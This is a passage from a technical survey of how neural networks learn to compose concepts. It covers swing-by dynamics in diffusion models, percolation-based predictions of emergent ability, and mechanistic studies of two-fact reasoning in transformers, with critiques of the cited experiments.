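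| Time | Size entry | Colour entry | Mixed entry | Colour output (target 1) | Squared distance from test target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4.84 |
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 2.24 |
| 1.4 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 1.8 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

The test error falls, rises by about 12% and falls again. The training error falls throughout, so an experimenter watching only that would miss the rise. With more concepts, the cycle of growth and suppression can repeat. Yang and colleagues produced test errors that fell three times with three concepts and four times with four, but they had to choose the signals and random seeds carefully.

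The same equations also produce a gap like the one Park and colleagues found between exaggerated and plain prompts, even though nothing in the equations switches on suddenly. Their strongest prompt had 2.75 times the usual change from red to blue. In the numerical example, a prompt with the same exaggeration takes the colour output past the halfway point at about time 4.0, and the plain prompt does so at about 5.6. The ratio of these times is 1.4, close to the ratio in their experiment, but the match is partly luck because it depends on the starting values.

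### The test in diffusion models

Yang and colleagues looked for swing-by dynamics in image generators by repeating the small blue circle experiment with diffusion models. Each circle's diameter was 70% or 30% of the image width. The difference between red and blue ranged from 0.2 to 0.7 across the datasets, while positions and background colours varied at random. Each model trained for 20,000 steps. The researchers used a classifier with 100% accuracy on held-out images to place the generated images in concept space, then averaged the results over 32 images and five random seeds.

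The results matched the theory in three ways. Changing the colour contrast reversed the order in which the models learned colour and size. The models' path through concept space bent temporarily towards the class with the stronger signal, and the error in that space fell, rose and fell again. The models' movement along this path also slowed roughly exponentially.

The rise and fall in error is the most useful of these results, because Park and colleagues' experiments had already shown the order of learning and the bent path, and many training processes slow down near the end. But this result doesn't show that a mixed entry, or anything like one, caused the reversal.

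Plotting each seed separately would be a stronger test than averaging over five seeds, which hides differences between runs. In the two-concept theory, a random start makes the mixed entry negative about half the time, and the colour output then first moves away from blue. If the same mechanism operates in diffusion models, some runs should show this initial move away from blue and others should not.

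Network size is another reason for caution. Yang and colleagues found the strongest reversals in deep linear networks with two inputs. With 64 inputs, progress slowed for a while but the test error didn't rise. This fits the theory, because the diagonal entries start out much larger than the mixed ones in a wide network, typically about eight times as large if U has 64 columns of random weights. Parts of a U-Net are wider still, but its label has only four numbers, so it isn't obvious which width matters.

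### Small starting weights and independent concepts

The proof assumes that all the entries of W start small and at similar sizes, and that each concept's rate is more than three times that of the next weaker one. Yang and colleagues say that their assumptions commonly hold in practice, but the constants in the proof together require starting entries below about 10⁻³⁵. The numerical example shows the same stages with starting entries around 0.01, so the mechanism works under much looser conditions than the proof requires.

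When the assumptions fail, a mixed entry can grow so large that it permanently suppresses a concept's own entry. In one three-concept example, the network learned to combine two of the concepts and never learned the third. Such a network also makes errors on the training examples of the missing concept, so the failure isn't only in combining concepts.

Yang and colleagues conclude that swing-by dynamics require depth, but later work suggests that this conclusion depends on their choice of independent concepts and a network with no constant term. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, solved similar equations for linear diffusion models and found that even a one-layer network can overshoot and turn back if it has a constant term and the average of the data isn't zero.

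Rydel found temporary reversals in one-layer networks that learned chains of relations instead of independent concepts. After 200 of these networks had learned two separate sets of facts, he added one fact that linked the sets. 162 of the networks then got at least one of the original facts wrong, and all but one of those later recovered.

Rydel's theory also predicted when each unseen combination would appear, with a median error of zero epochs across 16 rules of the form "relation x followed by relation y equals relation z". The slowest rule took 5.4 times as long to learn as the fastest in one-layer networks, but only 1.2 times as long in three-layer ones. Large differences in the data may therefore produce only small differences in timing in a deep network.

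Accuracy can also drop temporarily on examples a network was trained on. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) started classifiers from very small weights and saw training accuracy rise, fall and recover. This happened in linear networks with at least two layers and in nonlinear networks trained on standard image collections. In one linear case, they proved that accuracy approaches 100%, falls to zero and later returns to 100%. Their explanation for linear networks resembles that of Yang and colleagues, with the strongest components of the solution temporarily outweighing the rest. A dip in accuracy on a new combination is therefore weak evidence that a network has begun to memorize.

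Wang and Pehlevan's own experiments are the most direct challenge to using linear theory for image generators. Their equations predict that a pattern with one tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn. In fully connected networks trained on faces, it took only two to three times as long. In convolutional U-Nets, the kind of network that Yang and colleagues used, many patterns emerged at almost the same time. Narrow convolutional networks with 4 channels showed more of the predicted order than wide ones with 128.

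These results don't contradict the diffusion experiments on colour and size, because Wang and Pehlevan measured patterns across whole images rather than responses to a label. In Yang and colleagues' model, the label first passes through a small fully connected network, so concepts might keep their order even when image patterns do not. None of these studies separated the two effects.

The structured identity mapping task has no hierarchy of features, and the order of learning may need a different explanation for data that does. In *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models on data from simple grammars, in which small features combine into larger ones. The models learned the rules by grouping features that appear in similar contexts. Higher-level features depend on longer contexts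 and need more data, so a model trained on a medium-sized dataset produces samples that make sense locally but not as a whole.

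## Predicting the transition with percolation theory

Lubana and colleagues train a network on an artificial language, where it has to work out which unseen pairs of entities and properties are valid. To predict when this ability will appear, they use percolation theory, which describes how scattered clusters join into one as links accumulate at random. Their prediction depends only on the numbers of entities and properties, so an experimenter can calculate it before training.

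### A stricter definition of emergence

Lubana and colleagues call a capability emergent only if three things happen as the data, the computation or the network grows:

1. Performance on a task that needs the capability improves nonlinearly.
2. Performance on several tasks improves nonlinearly at the same time.
3. The network learns a structure underlying the data that helps it acquire the capability, and progress on the capability tracks the learning of that structure.

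When a liquid freezes, its particles settle into a crystal and many of its properties change together. Physicists track such a change with an order parameter, a number that measures how far the new structure has formed. In the artificial language, the corresponding order parameters are the share of sentences that follow the grammar and the share that pass the type check, which tests whether the words in a sentence belong together.

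Most researchers use the word "emergence" more loosely. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) traces the usual sense to a 2022 paper that called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. Neither definition requires an account of what the model has learned.

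Krakauer and colleagues reject both uses. In complexity science, a system has emergent properties when a description with fewer variables still predicts its behaviour. For example, fluid dynamics uses bulk quantities such as pressure to predict how water flows, without tracking each molecule. This definition doesn't require an abrupt change. They also argue that "learned" or "trained" is often the better word for a system that gets its structure from a complex environment. For such a system, a claim of emergence needs evidence about the internal mechanism as well as the behaviour.

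By this standard, Lubana and colleagues' first two conditions are unnecessary and the third is incomplete. A network could learn the concept classes by storing one class label for each of the 18,900 entities and properties, instead of storing 1.62 million valid pairs. That would be the kind of compression Krakauer and colleagues have in mind. But Lubana and colleagues inferred from the network's outputs that it had learned the classes, and did not look for such labels inside it.

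### Three phases of learning

The network learned the language in three phases, and the narrower tasks improved at or soon after the start of each one:

| Approximate start | What the network learns | What improves in the narrower tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 steps | Grammar | Token-by-token accuracy on unscrambling starts to rise, but performance on both tasks is still poor |
| Step 1,000 | Which subjects and objects go with which verbs | Unscrambling and conditional generation jump soon afterwards, mainly on sentences that need only grammar and verbs |
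| Step 10,000 | Which descriptors go with which entities | After a short delay, both tasks improve roughly in line with the logarithm of training time |

The second change was the most abrupt. The score on verbs went from almost zero to perfect just as grammatical accuracy first reached its peak. The score on descriptors stayed slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, then climbed slowly to 30–35% in the third phase.

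Lubana and colleagues argue that a network relying on memorized pairs could not score that high. Their estimate of the best it could do is

accuracy = 0.1 + 0.15 × (share of training pairs memorized)

where 0.1 is the score for guessing and 0.15 is the fraction of valid pairs that can appear in training. About a quarter of the sentences contain descriptors, so the network sees 320,000 of these in 10,000 steps. If it has to see a pair four times to memorize it, it can have memorized at most 80,000 of the 243,000 training pairs, which gives a score of 15%. Memorizing all of them would give 25%.

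However, a score of 30–35% doesn't rule out memorization. The estimate suits a test that picks valid pairs at random and checks whether the network recognizes them, but in free generation the network produces the pairs itself. A network that had memorized every training pair could use only those and score 100%. One that had memorized a third of an entity's training properties could use them a third of the time, guess otherwise, and score about 40%.

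A comparison of probabilities is better evidence. The network gave similar probabilities to sentences that used only training pairs and sentences that could use any valid pair, most of which never appear in training. It gave much lower probabilities to grammatical sentences whose words did not belong together. This suggests real generalization. However, the probabilities cover whole sentences, including the verbs, so a test of descriptors alone on withheld pairs would be more convincing.

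### How percolation works

Imagine a graph with a node for every entity and every property, and a link between two nodes once the network has seen them together. Lubana and colleagues assume that the network can infer an unseen pair if a path of links joins its two ends. They give an example with three entities and three properties:

| | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | seen | seen | |
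| Lawyer | seen | | |
| Telephone | | | seen |

No training example describes a lawyer as stoic, but "lawyer" is linked to "walk", "walk" to "man", and "man" to "stoic". Lawyers and men both walk, so they are probably the same kind of thing, and lawyers can probably be stoic too. No path leads from "lawyer" to "ring", so the network has no basis for inferring that lawyers ring.

Matrices can also be used to count these routes. Let D be the table above, with 1 for each seen pair and 0 elsewhere. The entries of (DDᵀ)ⁿD count the routes with 2n + 1 links between each entity and each property. For n = 1, the entry for "lawyer" and "stoic" is 1, because the route just described is the only one with three links. The entry for "lawyer" and "ring" is 0 for every n, because no route connects them.

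Now suppose that each possible link is present with probability p, in a graph with |E| entities and |K| properties. An entity has links to about p|K| properties, and each of those leads to about p|E| other entities. Going from entities to properties and back therefore multiplies the number of entities reached by about p²|E||K|. If this number is below 1, the spread dies out and the clusters stay small. If it is above 1, the spread continues until it covers a large part of the graph. The percolation threshold is the point where it equals 1:

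p_c = 1 / √(|E||K|)

There are |E||K| possible links, so the threshold corresponds to about √(|E||K|) actual links. In the equivalent condition from *Random Oxford Graphs*, a giant cluster appears when the average number of links per node on one side times the average on the other exceeds 1.

For one class in the artificial language, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the threshold is about 402 links, or 0.25% of the valid pairs. At that point, the average entity has 4.5 links and the average property has 0.22. Doubling the number of properties raises the threshold by a factor of 1.41, to 569 links.

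The largest cluster grows quickly above the threshold. The standard equations for large random graphs give these figures for one class:

| Links | Share of all pairs seen | Entities in the largest cluster | Properties in the largest cluster | Share of all pairs it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 604 | 0.4% | 79% | 23% | 18% |
| 805 | 0.5% | 96% | 35% | 33% |
| 1,610 | 1.0% | nearly 100% | 59% | 59% |

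If the theory is right, a network that has seen 1% of the pairs can infer more than half of all pairs. The transition would be more gradual in practice, because 90 entities is a small number for these equations.

### Testing the square-root law

Because the network sees about the same number of descriptive sentences at every step, Lubana and colleagues predict that the time of the third transition is proportional to √|K|. They tested this on 16 versions of the language, each with 900 entities and between 14,800 and 38,800 properties. Over this range, the predicted transition time increases by a factor of 1.62.

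The researchers plotted the network's scores against the number of steps divided by √|K|. If the prediction is right, the curves for all the languages should bend at the same place. The curves did this for both the descriptor score and the probability the network gave to valid descriptors. The result also held in languages with 1,800 entities and in those with two classes. The grammar and verb transitions served as a control. Their timing did not depend on |K|, which makes sense because all the extra properties were descriptors.

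For unscrambling, the transition time on descriptive sentences instead grew roughly as |K|^1.5, a 4.2-fold increase over the same range. A separate analysis, which fitted two straight lines to each curve and recorded where they met, gave an exponent of 1.4. With 1,800 entities, the exponent was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for these exponents, but suspect that learning to unscramble interacts with the complexity of the language.

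They also measured how highly the network ranked valid descriptors among all its options during unscrambling. That ranking changed on the square-root schedule, even though accuracy on the task did not. The network may therefore learn the classes when the theory predicts and only later learn to use them for unscrambling.

The different exponents fit poorly with the three-part definition, which requires several tasks to improve at the same time. As the number of properties grows, the transition in unscrambling lags further behind the one in free generation.

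The evidence for the square-root law is also less precise than it looks. For free generation, Lubana and colleagues had trouble defining an automatic way to locate the bend, so they relied on how well the curves lined up. Some of their plots also rescale the vertical axis, which makes the curves easier to align. An exponent of 0.67 would predict a delay by a factor of 1.90 instead of the square-root law's 1.62, a difference that is hard to judge by eye.

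Two further predictions would make good tests of the theory. It treats entities and properties alike, so doubling the number of entities should also delay the transition by a factor of 1.41. Lubana and colleagues trained networks with 900 and 1,800 entities, but they report only how the number of properties affected each group. The number of classes should make no difference, since ten classes need about 402 links each and two classes need about 2,012 each, roughly 4,025 in total either way.

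### The transition comes much later than the threshold

The theory is much worse at predicting when the transition happens. Each step has 128 sentences, a quarter of them descriptive, so each of the ten classes gets about 3.2 descriptive sentences per step and passes 402 links at about step 127. The observed transition came at around step 10,000, roughly 80 times later.

By then, the scattered clusters have long since merged. The network has seen about 73% of the training pairs, and around 200 three-link paths connect the two members of each unseen valid pair.

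This doesn't refute Lubana and colleagues, who claim only that the transition time is proportional to √|K|. But it means that something other than the connectivity of the data must cause most of the delay. One possibility is that a link counts only after the network has seen the pair several times. Treating the sightings as random gives these predictions:

| Sightings needed per link | Predicted transition | Exponent for the number of properties |
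|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 127 | 0.50 |
| 2 | about step 1,500 | 0.73 |
| 4 | about step 7,300 | 0.85 |

Requiring four sightings of each pair gives roughly the right transition time but the wrong exponent. Repeated sightings of the same pair become rarer in a larger language, so the predicted delay grows faster than the square root.

Another possibility is that the network can't follow long paths, which are often the only ones available near the threshold. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that a transformer with L layers can handle graphs in which the shortest path between any two connected nodes has at most 3ᴸ links, or nine links for two layers. However, those transformers receive the graph as input, and Lubana and colleagues' network has to store it in its weights.

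If the network can use only paths of three links, a typical pair has such a path once the class has about (|E||K|)^(2/3) links, or roughly 3,000. That happens at about step 1,000, still ten times too early. The exponent would be 0.67 in this case, so measuring it precisely could give some indication of how far the network follows the links.

The attention maps suggest a third explanation, that much of the delay may come from learning to attend to the subject. The network needs to use the subject to choose a suitable descriptor, but in the averaged maps, the positions of the linking verb and the descriptor gave the subject little weight until after step 30,000. This would explain why the transition is late, but not why its timing depends on the square root of the number of properties.

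### Does the network follow the links?

Even a perfect match with the square-root law would not show that the network makes inferences along paths. Lubana and colleagues point out that the threshold for community detection, the statistical problem of sorting a graph's nodes into groups, scales the same way. A network that grouped entities by how many properties they share could therefore follow the law without tracing paths.

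The two explanations make different predictions when the data contain a few unusual pairs. Suppose one sentence describes a man ringing a doorbell. This links "man" to "ring", which joins the human cluster to the telephone cluster. If any path is enough, the network should now accept sentences about telephones walking. If it groups entities by their overall overlap, one odd sentence should make little difference. The classes in the artificial language never mix, so the published experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. Adding a small share of sentences that cross class boundaries would help.

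Connectivity was clearly not enough in one case. Ramesh and colleagues trained a direct-format network on 500 of the 625 pairs of bijections, and it failed on new pairs. If each function is a node and each training pair is a link, the percolation threshold is 25 links, so the graph was far above it. However, the network's task was harder, since it had to compute an output instead of judging whether two words belong together.

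Simpler models provide some evidence that connectivity affects which solution training finds. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, trained models to fill in missing numbers in a table. They count two known numbers as connected if a chain of known numbers links them, each sharing a row or column with the next.

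In one 3 × 3 table, the corners were 1, 3, 3 and 9, the centre was 5, and the other four numbers were missing. The corners share no row or column with the centre, so the table has two disconnected parts. Some ways of filling the gaps make every row a multiple of the same row, but the model did not find one. Its training split into two independent problems, one for the corners and one for the centre.

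Both the connectivity of the known numbers and the size of the starting weights affected which solution the models found. When the known numbers were connected and the starting weights were small, the models consistently found the simplest solution, the one with the lowest matrix rank. With large starting weights, they usually missed it even when the known numbers were connected.

Chang and colleagues provide the closest test in transformers. Their coverage measure also depends on paths through a graph, where each link represents one swap of interchangeable fragments. As in the artificial language, a path alone was not enough. Accuracy rose sharply only when the training set was about four times as large as one that already gave every relevant test input a path.

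Fragments that led to the same intermediate result had similar representations inside the network, and these were more similar when the training data contained more evidence that the fragments were interchangeable. Inputs outside coverage showed no such pattern. These results fit a gradual accumulation of evidence better than a rule in which a single path is enough.

### Other percolation models and their rivals

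Several theories apply percolation to other parts of learning. In *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023), a continuous route to a low error rate opens only when the network is large enough. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) instead build a graph of skills, linking two skills when they occur together often enough in the training text and the model has learned their prerequisites. As the computing budget grows, a giant cluster forms and the model can suddenly combine most pairs of skills.

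Their theory assumes that a model that can combine skill A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. This corresponds to Lubana and colleagues' assumption about paths, and it needs testing. The results in *When Skills Fail to Compose* give some reason to doubt it, since skills that worked separately often worked poorly together.

In "In-Context Learning of Representations" (*ICLR*), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, a large pretrained language model with open weights. They arranged common words such as "apple" and "bird" on an invented grid and gave the model a long list of the words visited on a random walk around the grid. The model had to name a neighbour of the last word. As the list got longer, accuracy improved slowly at first and then much faster, and the list length at which it sped up grew as a power of the grid size.

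They suggest that the change happens when the model has pieced together a large connected part of the grid, but they call the analogy "still loose". Their grids were small, and they say a proper test would need graphs whose sizes differ by a factor of at least 100.

Percolation theory is also hard to apply here because each move in a random walk starts where the previous one ended, so the links in the list always form one connected cluster. If separate clusters merge, they must do so in the model's internal representation of the grid. A follow-up, *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), reports that models often can't use such a representation flexibly even after forming it.

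In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) generate artificial data from clusters exactly at the percolation threshold. The clusters' natural hierarchy and wide range of sizes make them useful for checking tools that look for concepts inside networks. In *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025), the giant cluster consists of neurons instead of data, and the transition fades in larger models. Neither study tests the square-root law.

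Research on chaining two facts suggests a different kind of threshold, based on how much practice a network gets at combining facts, which the percolation model leaves out. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which transformers generalized only if the training data contained more than about 5.4 two-fact examples for each individual fact. In a standard set of questions, this ratio is only about 0.5. Researchers raised it to 6.25 by adding links to the set's graph of facts, and their model then generalized to some new questions. However, the added links also made the graph better connected, so either practice or connectivity could explain the result.

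*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) uses a different idea from physics, nucleation, in which a droplet or crystal has to reach a critical size before it can grow. Its main tests concern induction, where a language model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. The researchers fixed the constants in their equation before measuring the models they used to test it. An experimenter could test the percolation model in a similar way, by using the smaller languages to estimate the constant that relates √|K| to training time, then predicting the step at which the transition will occur in a language with 38,800 properties.

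## Finding how the network composes

Networks with very different internals can produce the same accuracy curve. One might store each function once and reuse it, another might keep copies of each function in several layers, and a third might store a separate answer for every combination. To tell these apart, researchers have to examine the activations or alter them and see how the output changes.

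### Selecting a function and applying it

Ramesh and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to study transformers trained on chains of bijections in the step-by-step format. They applied the network's output layer directly to the activations after each sublayer and checked whether the top-ranked token was already correct. In a 12-layer transformer, accuracy rose sharply after feed-forward sublayers near the end of the network and rarely rose after attention sublayers. In a one-layer transformer, the whole gain came after the feed-forward sublayer.

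Attention patterns are hard to read in a deep network, so the researchers examined those of a one-layer transformer trained on 50 chains of functions. Each position attended to two tokens: the symbol for the current function and the data token it applies to. The pattern was the same whichever functions the chain contained.

This closely matches the one-layer transformer they built by hand for their proof. Its attention sublayer uses positions to find the right function symbol. Its feed-forward sublayer has one hidden unit for each pair of function and data token, or 21 × 10 = 210 units. The unit for "F1 and 4" switches on only when both are present, and its outgoing weights produce the answer. Trained networks needed about 500 hidden units.

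Ramesh and colleagues conclude that attention selects the function and the feed-forward sublayer applies it. In a one-layer network, the architecture almost forces this division. The position that predicts the next token holds neither the function symbol nor the relevant data token, so attention has to fetch both. If the attention weights depend only on position, attention outputs the sum of a vector for the function and a vector for the data token. An output layer alone can't produce the right answers from that sum for even two different bijections, so the feed-forward sublayer has to apply the function.

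The evidence for the 12-layer network is weaker. A jump in probe accuracy shows where the answer becomes readable by the output layer, but earlier layers may have computed part of it in another form. The attention maps come only from the one-layer network, and Ramesh and colleagues did not intervene on either network. A direct test would replace the information that attention copies from the symbol for F1 with the information it would copy from the symbol for F2. If the output changed to F2's answer for the same data, attention would be selecting the function.

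### One adder for numbers and variables

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a network can reuse one module. Each sequence assigns numbers to letters and ends with a sum to complete, as in "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", so the network has to look up variables and add numbers. There are 12 variables, and the sums are modulo 59, which means they start again from 0 after 58.

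The researchers withheld about 30% of the 3,481 possible number pairs from training in every form, so if they withheld 1 + 3, they also withheld "c = 1, c + 3". They also kept some variables out of the first position in the sum and others out of the second. A small transformer with two attention layers scored 99.4% on the withheld number pairs and 99.6% on variables in new positions. To generalize, it needed about a quarter of the number pairs in training, and about one sum of two variables for every five sums of plain numbers.

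The trained network works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the letter before it, so the position of 17 also carries a label for b. The final "=" attends to both terms of the sum and picks up the labels of any variables.
2. In the second layer, the "=" attends to the numbers whose labels match, and to any plain number in the sum. It copies both numbers.
3. The feed-forward sublayer adds them.

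The adder is not a lookup table. For numbers n and m, the input to a hidden unit has the form

cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

where k is a whole number, and α and β are constants. Squaring this sum, for example, gives several terms, one of which depends only on n + m and repeats every 59. Across many units, these terms reinforce one another at the correct answer. The network can therefore add pairs it has never seen.

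To test whether sums with and without variables use the same adder, Exoo and colleagues compared the vectors at the "=" just before the feed-forward sublayer. The vectors were very similar when the numbers being added matched, whether those numbers came from variables or appeared directly in the sum. They then isolated the adder by giving it only the vectors for the two numbers. Across all pairs, it got only two wrong, an accuracy of 99.94%.

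They did not swap activations between sequences, the usual causal test. Swapping would probably add little here, because the rest of the computation depends only on the vector at the "=". If two sequences produce the same vector there, the network must compute their answers in the same way.

A bigger limitation is that the design favours sharing. The network has one attention head per layer, and Exoo and colleagues removed one of its two feed-forward sublayers after finding it unnecessary. The second layer copies every number through the same weights, so the network has little opportunity to build two adders. A network with more heads and both feed-forward sublayers would be a harder test.

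Training had three phases. In about the first 5,000 steps, the network learned to add plain numbers. Accuracy on sums with variables then jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the network began to find the variables and match their labels at the "=". The last phase, around steps 14,500 to 16,000, fixed a problem with one variable, b, in a place where it had never appeared in training. A second run showed the same two jumps at different times, with a different variable causing the problem, but the detailed analysis covers only the first run.

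The first jump fits the multiplicative account, because the network could already add, and it gained the composed ability once it could look up variables. The second jump fits less well, because the network could look up b in one place but not in the other, so lookup was not yet a single general ability.

Exoo and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, one large gradient step can create the matching rule. They assume that the adder and the first layer already work. Attending to the assigned number then helps the adder produce the right answer, so the gradient strengthens attention to it. That number always carries the same label as the variable in the sum, and the step adds approximately

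Σᵥ ℓᵥ(ℓᵥ + p)ᵀ

to the second layer's attention weights, where ℓᵥ is the label of variable v and p marks the final position. The ℓᵥℓᵥᵀ part makes matching labels attract each other. The part with p draws some attention to every assignment, and further training would have to weaken it.

The proof assumes many more numbers and positions than variables. Its error term is on the order of V(1/N + 1/T) for V variables, N numbers and T positions. With the experiment's values of 12, 59 and 16, this is about 0.95, almost as large as the matching term. The theorem therefore suggests why training moves towards the matching rule, but its guarantee doesn't cover the network trained in the experiment.

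### Two facts in a single pass

In those sums, the prompt contains every number the network needs. Composition is harder when the network has to retrieve both facts from its weights. Given "Barack, wife, born in", for example, it has to answer "1964" without first writing "Michelle". Michelle is called the bridge entity because she links the two facts.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. Every fact appeared on its own in the training data. They also trained the network on questions that combined two facts. These questions used 95% of the facts (the familiar facts) and left out the other 5% (the reserved facts). They then tested the network on new questions that combined either two familiar facts or two reserved ones.

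The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new questions about familiar facts was still below 10%. That accuracy approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps. The network showed no sign of success on reserved facts, even after 2 million steps.

The delay depended on the number of two-fact training questions per familiar fact. With 18 questions per fact, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping this ratio fixed made no real difference.

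Wang and colleagues used causal tracing to find out how the network answered. They ran the network on one question, then on the same question with one token changed. They copied a single activation from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the answer depended on that activation.

They found that the lower layers looked up the first fact and represented the bridge entity at the position of the first relation ("wife"). The upper layers used that representation to look up the second fact. The bridge entity could be read from that position even before the network could answer new questions, but at first it had little effect on the answer. Its effect grew during the long delay.

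This suggests why the network fails on reserved facts. As the depth argument predicts, a network that answers in one pass needs a second copy of any fact it uses in the second step. Training rewards storing a fact in the upper layers only if that fact appears as the second step of a training question.

The same account explains why the network eventually stops memorizing. With nine questions per familiar fact, memorizing everything means storing about 342,000 answers as well as the 40,000 facts. Composing needs only two copies of every fact, or 80,000 items. Wang and colleagues used weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so favours the more compact solution, and increasing it shortened the delay.

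Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the network had to compare two entities by an attribute such as age. It could look up both facts at once in the lower layers, so it didn't need a second copy. It succeeded on reserved facts too. In the other, Wang and colleagues made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four. The network then learned to answer two-fact questions about reserved facts, although much more slowly than questions about familiar ones.

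### Why a known fact can fail in the second step

Since Wang and colleagues tested reserved facts in both steps at once, their results don't show which step fails. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested the steps separately. Their network eventually handled a reserved fact in the first step but never in the second. They also removed some familiar facts from the second step of every training question while leaving them in the first. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step.

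The difference arises because a transformer's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. "Barack, wife" is both a single-fact question and the beginning of the two-fact question "Barack, wife, born in", so the activations at "wife" are identical in both. Training on the single fact therefore also trains the first step of the two-fact question. Training on a single fact about Michelle doesn't train the second step in this way, because that fact contains her name and the two-fact question doesn't.

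Ye and colleagues also show that a probe can be misleading. While the network was still memorizing, the logit lens read the correct bridge entity from 92% of the activations they tested for familiar facts, yet the network could not answer new questions. Their stricter test moves the activation for Michelle from one question into another, such as "Ada, teacher, lives in", and succeeds only if the network then answers with the place where Michelle lives. The test almost never succeeded during memorization, but it succeeded after the network learned to answer new questions.

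*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* explains why training on single facts doesn't prepare the upper layers for the second step. When the network answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only translate it into an output. In a further experiment, the researchers trained just the upper layers on reserved facts, supplying each entity and relation as internal activations instead of tokens. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, even though training included no two-fact questions about reserved facts.

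### Whether the long training is worth its cost

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied transformers that share weights across layers, which can learn to use reserved facts in both steps of a two-fact question. With ordinary training data, this took more than a million training steps. Adding two-fact questions that paired each reserved fact with familiar ones, in both the first and the second step, reduced this to about 300,000. Both networks represented the bridge entity in their middle layers, and they adapted equally well to new facts. Long training is therefore a substitute for missing examples, and is worthwhile mainly when such examples are scarce.

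In another network, He and colleagues added questions that used reserved facts only in the second step. Accuracy on questions about reserved facts again rose late, but the logit lens did not find the bridge entity. They call this "fake" grokking. The logit lens may miss a bridge entity that is present, so this result alone is weak evidence of a different mechanism. The case is stronger because the networks also differed after further training on new facts. This network learned the new facts individually but could not combine them with old ones.

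Even the networks that represented the bridge entity had limited success with 2,000 new facts. They could use a new fact in the first step almost immediately but failed to use one in the second step, although they often found the right bridge entity. To succeed, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

A missing second copy can't fully explain this failure, because the same weights handle both steps in these networks. The network may also fail because its representation of the bridge entity as the first step's output is too different from its representation of that entity as an input. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that this mismatch can prevent two-step reasoning in a simplified model. The model succeeds only if its training includes "identity bridges", examples that map an entity to itself. Without them, the two representations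 stay almost unrelated.

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that adding such examples lets transformers answer two-fact questions they otherwise get wrong. But it concludes that standard transformers tend to learn a shortcut instead of reasoning in two steps.

### Composition or a repaired data format

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a standard transformer to use reserved facts in both steps by changing only the training data. They showed every fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder in front:

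| Example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fact question | Barack | wife | born in | 1964 |
| Ordinary single fact | Michelle | born in | | 1964 |
| Added format | placeholder | Michelle | born in | 1964 |

The added format puts "born in" in the same position as in the two-fact question, and Michelle in the position where the network would otherwise have to work out the bridge entity.

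On a small set of 4,000 facts about 200 entities, accuracy on two-fact questions about reserved facts eventually reached 100% with the added format but stayed near zero without it. On Wang and colleagues' full set of 40,000 facts, accuracy rose later and did not reach 100% in the same number of steps.

Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the new training data:

- When only reserved facts appeared in the added format, the network still failed on two-fact questions about them.
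- When all the familiar facts but only some of the reserved ones appeared in the added format, the network had partial success on the small set and failed on the full set.
- When they removed all the two-fact training questions from the small set, the network failed even on familiar facts.

The last result is evidence of composition because the added examples contain only single facts. The network must use questions about familiar facts to learn how to combine facts, and then apply this to the reserved ones. The method also uses data efficiently, since the small set needs 4,000 extra examples, one per fact, while there are about 80,000 possible two-fact questions.

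But the partial-exposure result shows that the network still depends on the data format. It saw every familiar fact in both formats, which on the small set gave it 3,800 examples of how a fact carries over to the added format. If it had learned a general rule from these, it could have applied it to the remaining reserved facts, but its success was limited by how many reserved facts it had seen in the added format. So the repair lets the network combine facts in new ways, but only after it has seen each fact in the format the second step needs. Abedsoltan and colleagues found a similar limit in their parity experiment.

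Venuto and Venuto measured only accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the repaired network finds the bridge entity or takes a shortcut. This is worth checking because the "fake" grokking that He and colleagues describe also arose when the extra data covered reserved facts only in the second step. A good test would be to move the activation for the bridge entity into another question, as Ye and colleagues did.

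## Testing the findings on large pretrained language models

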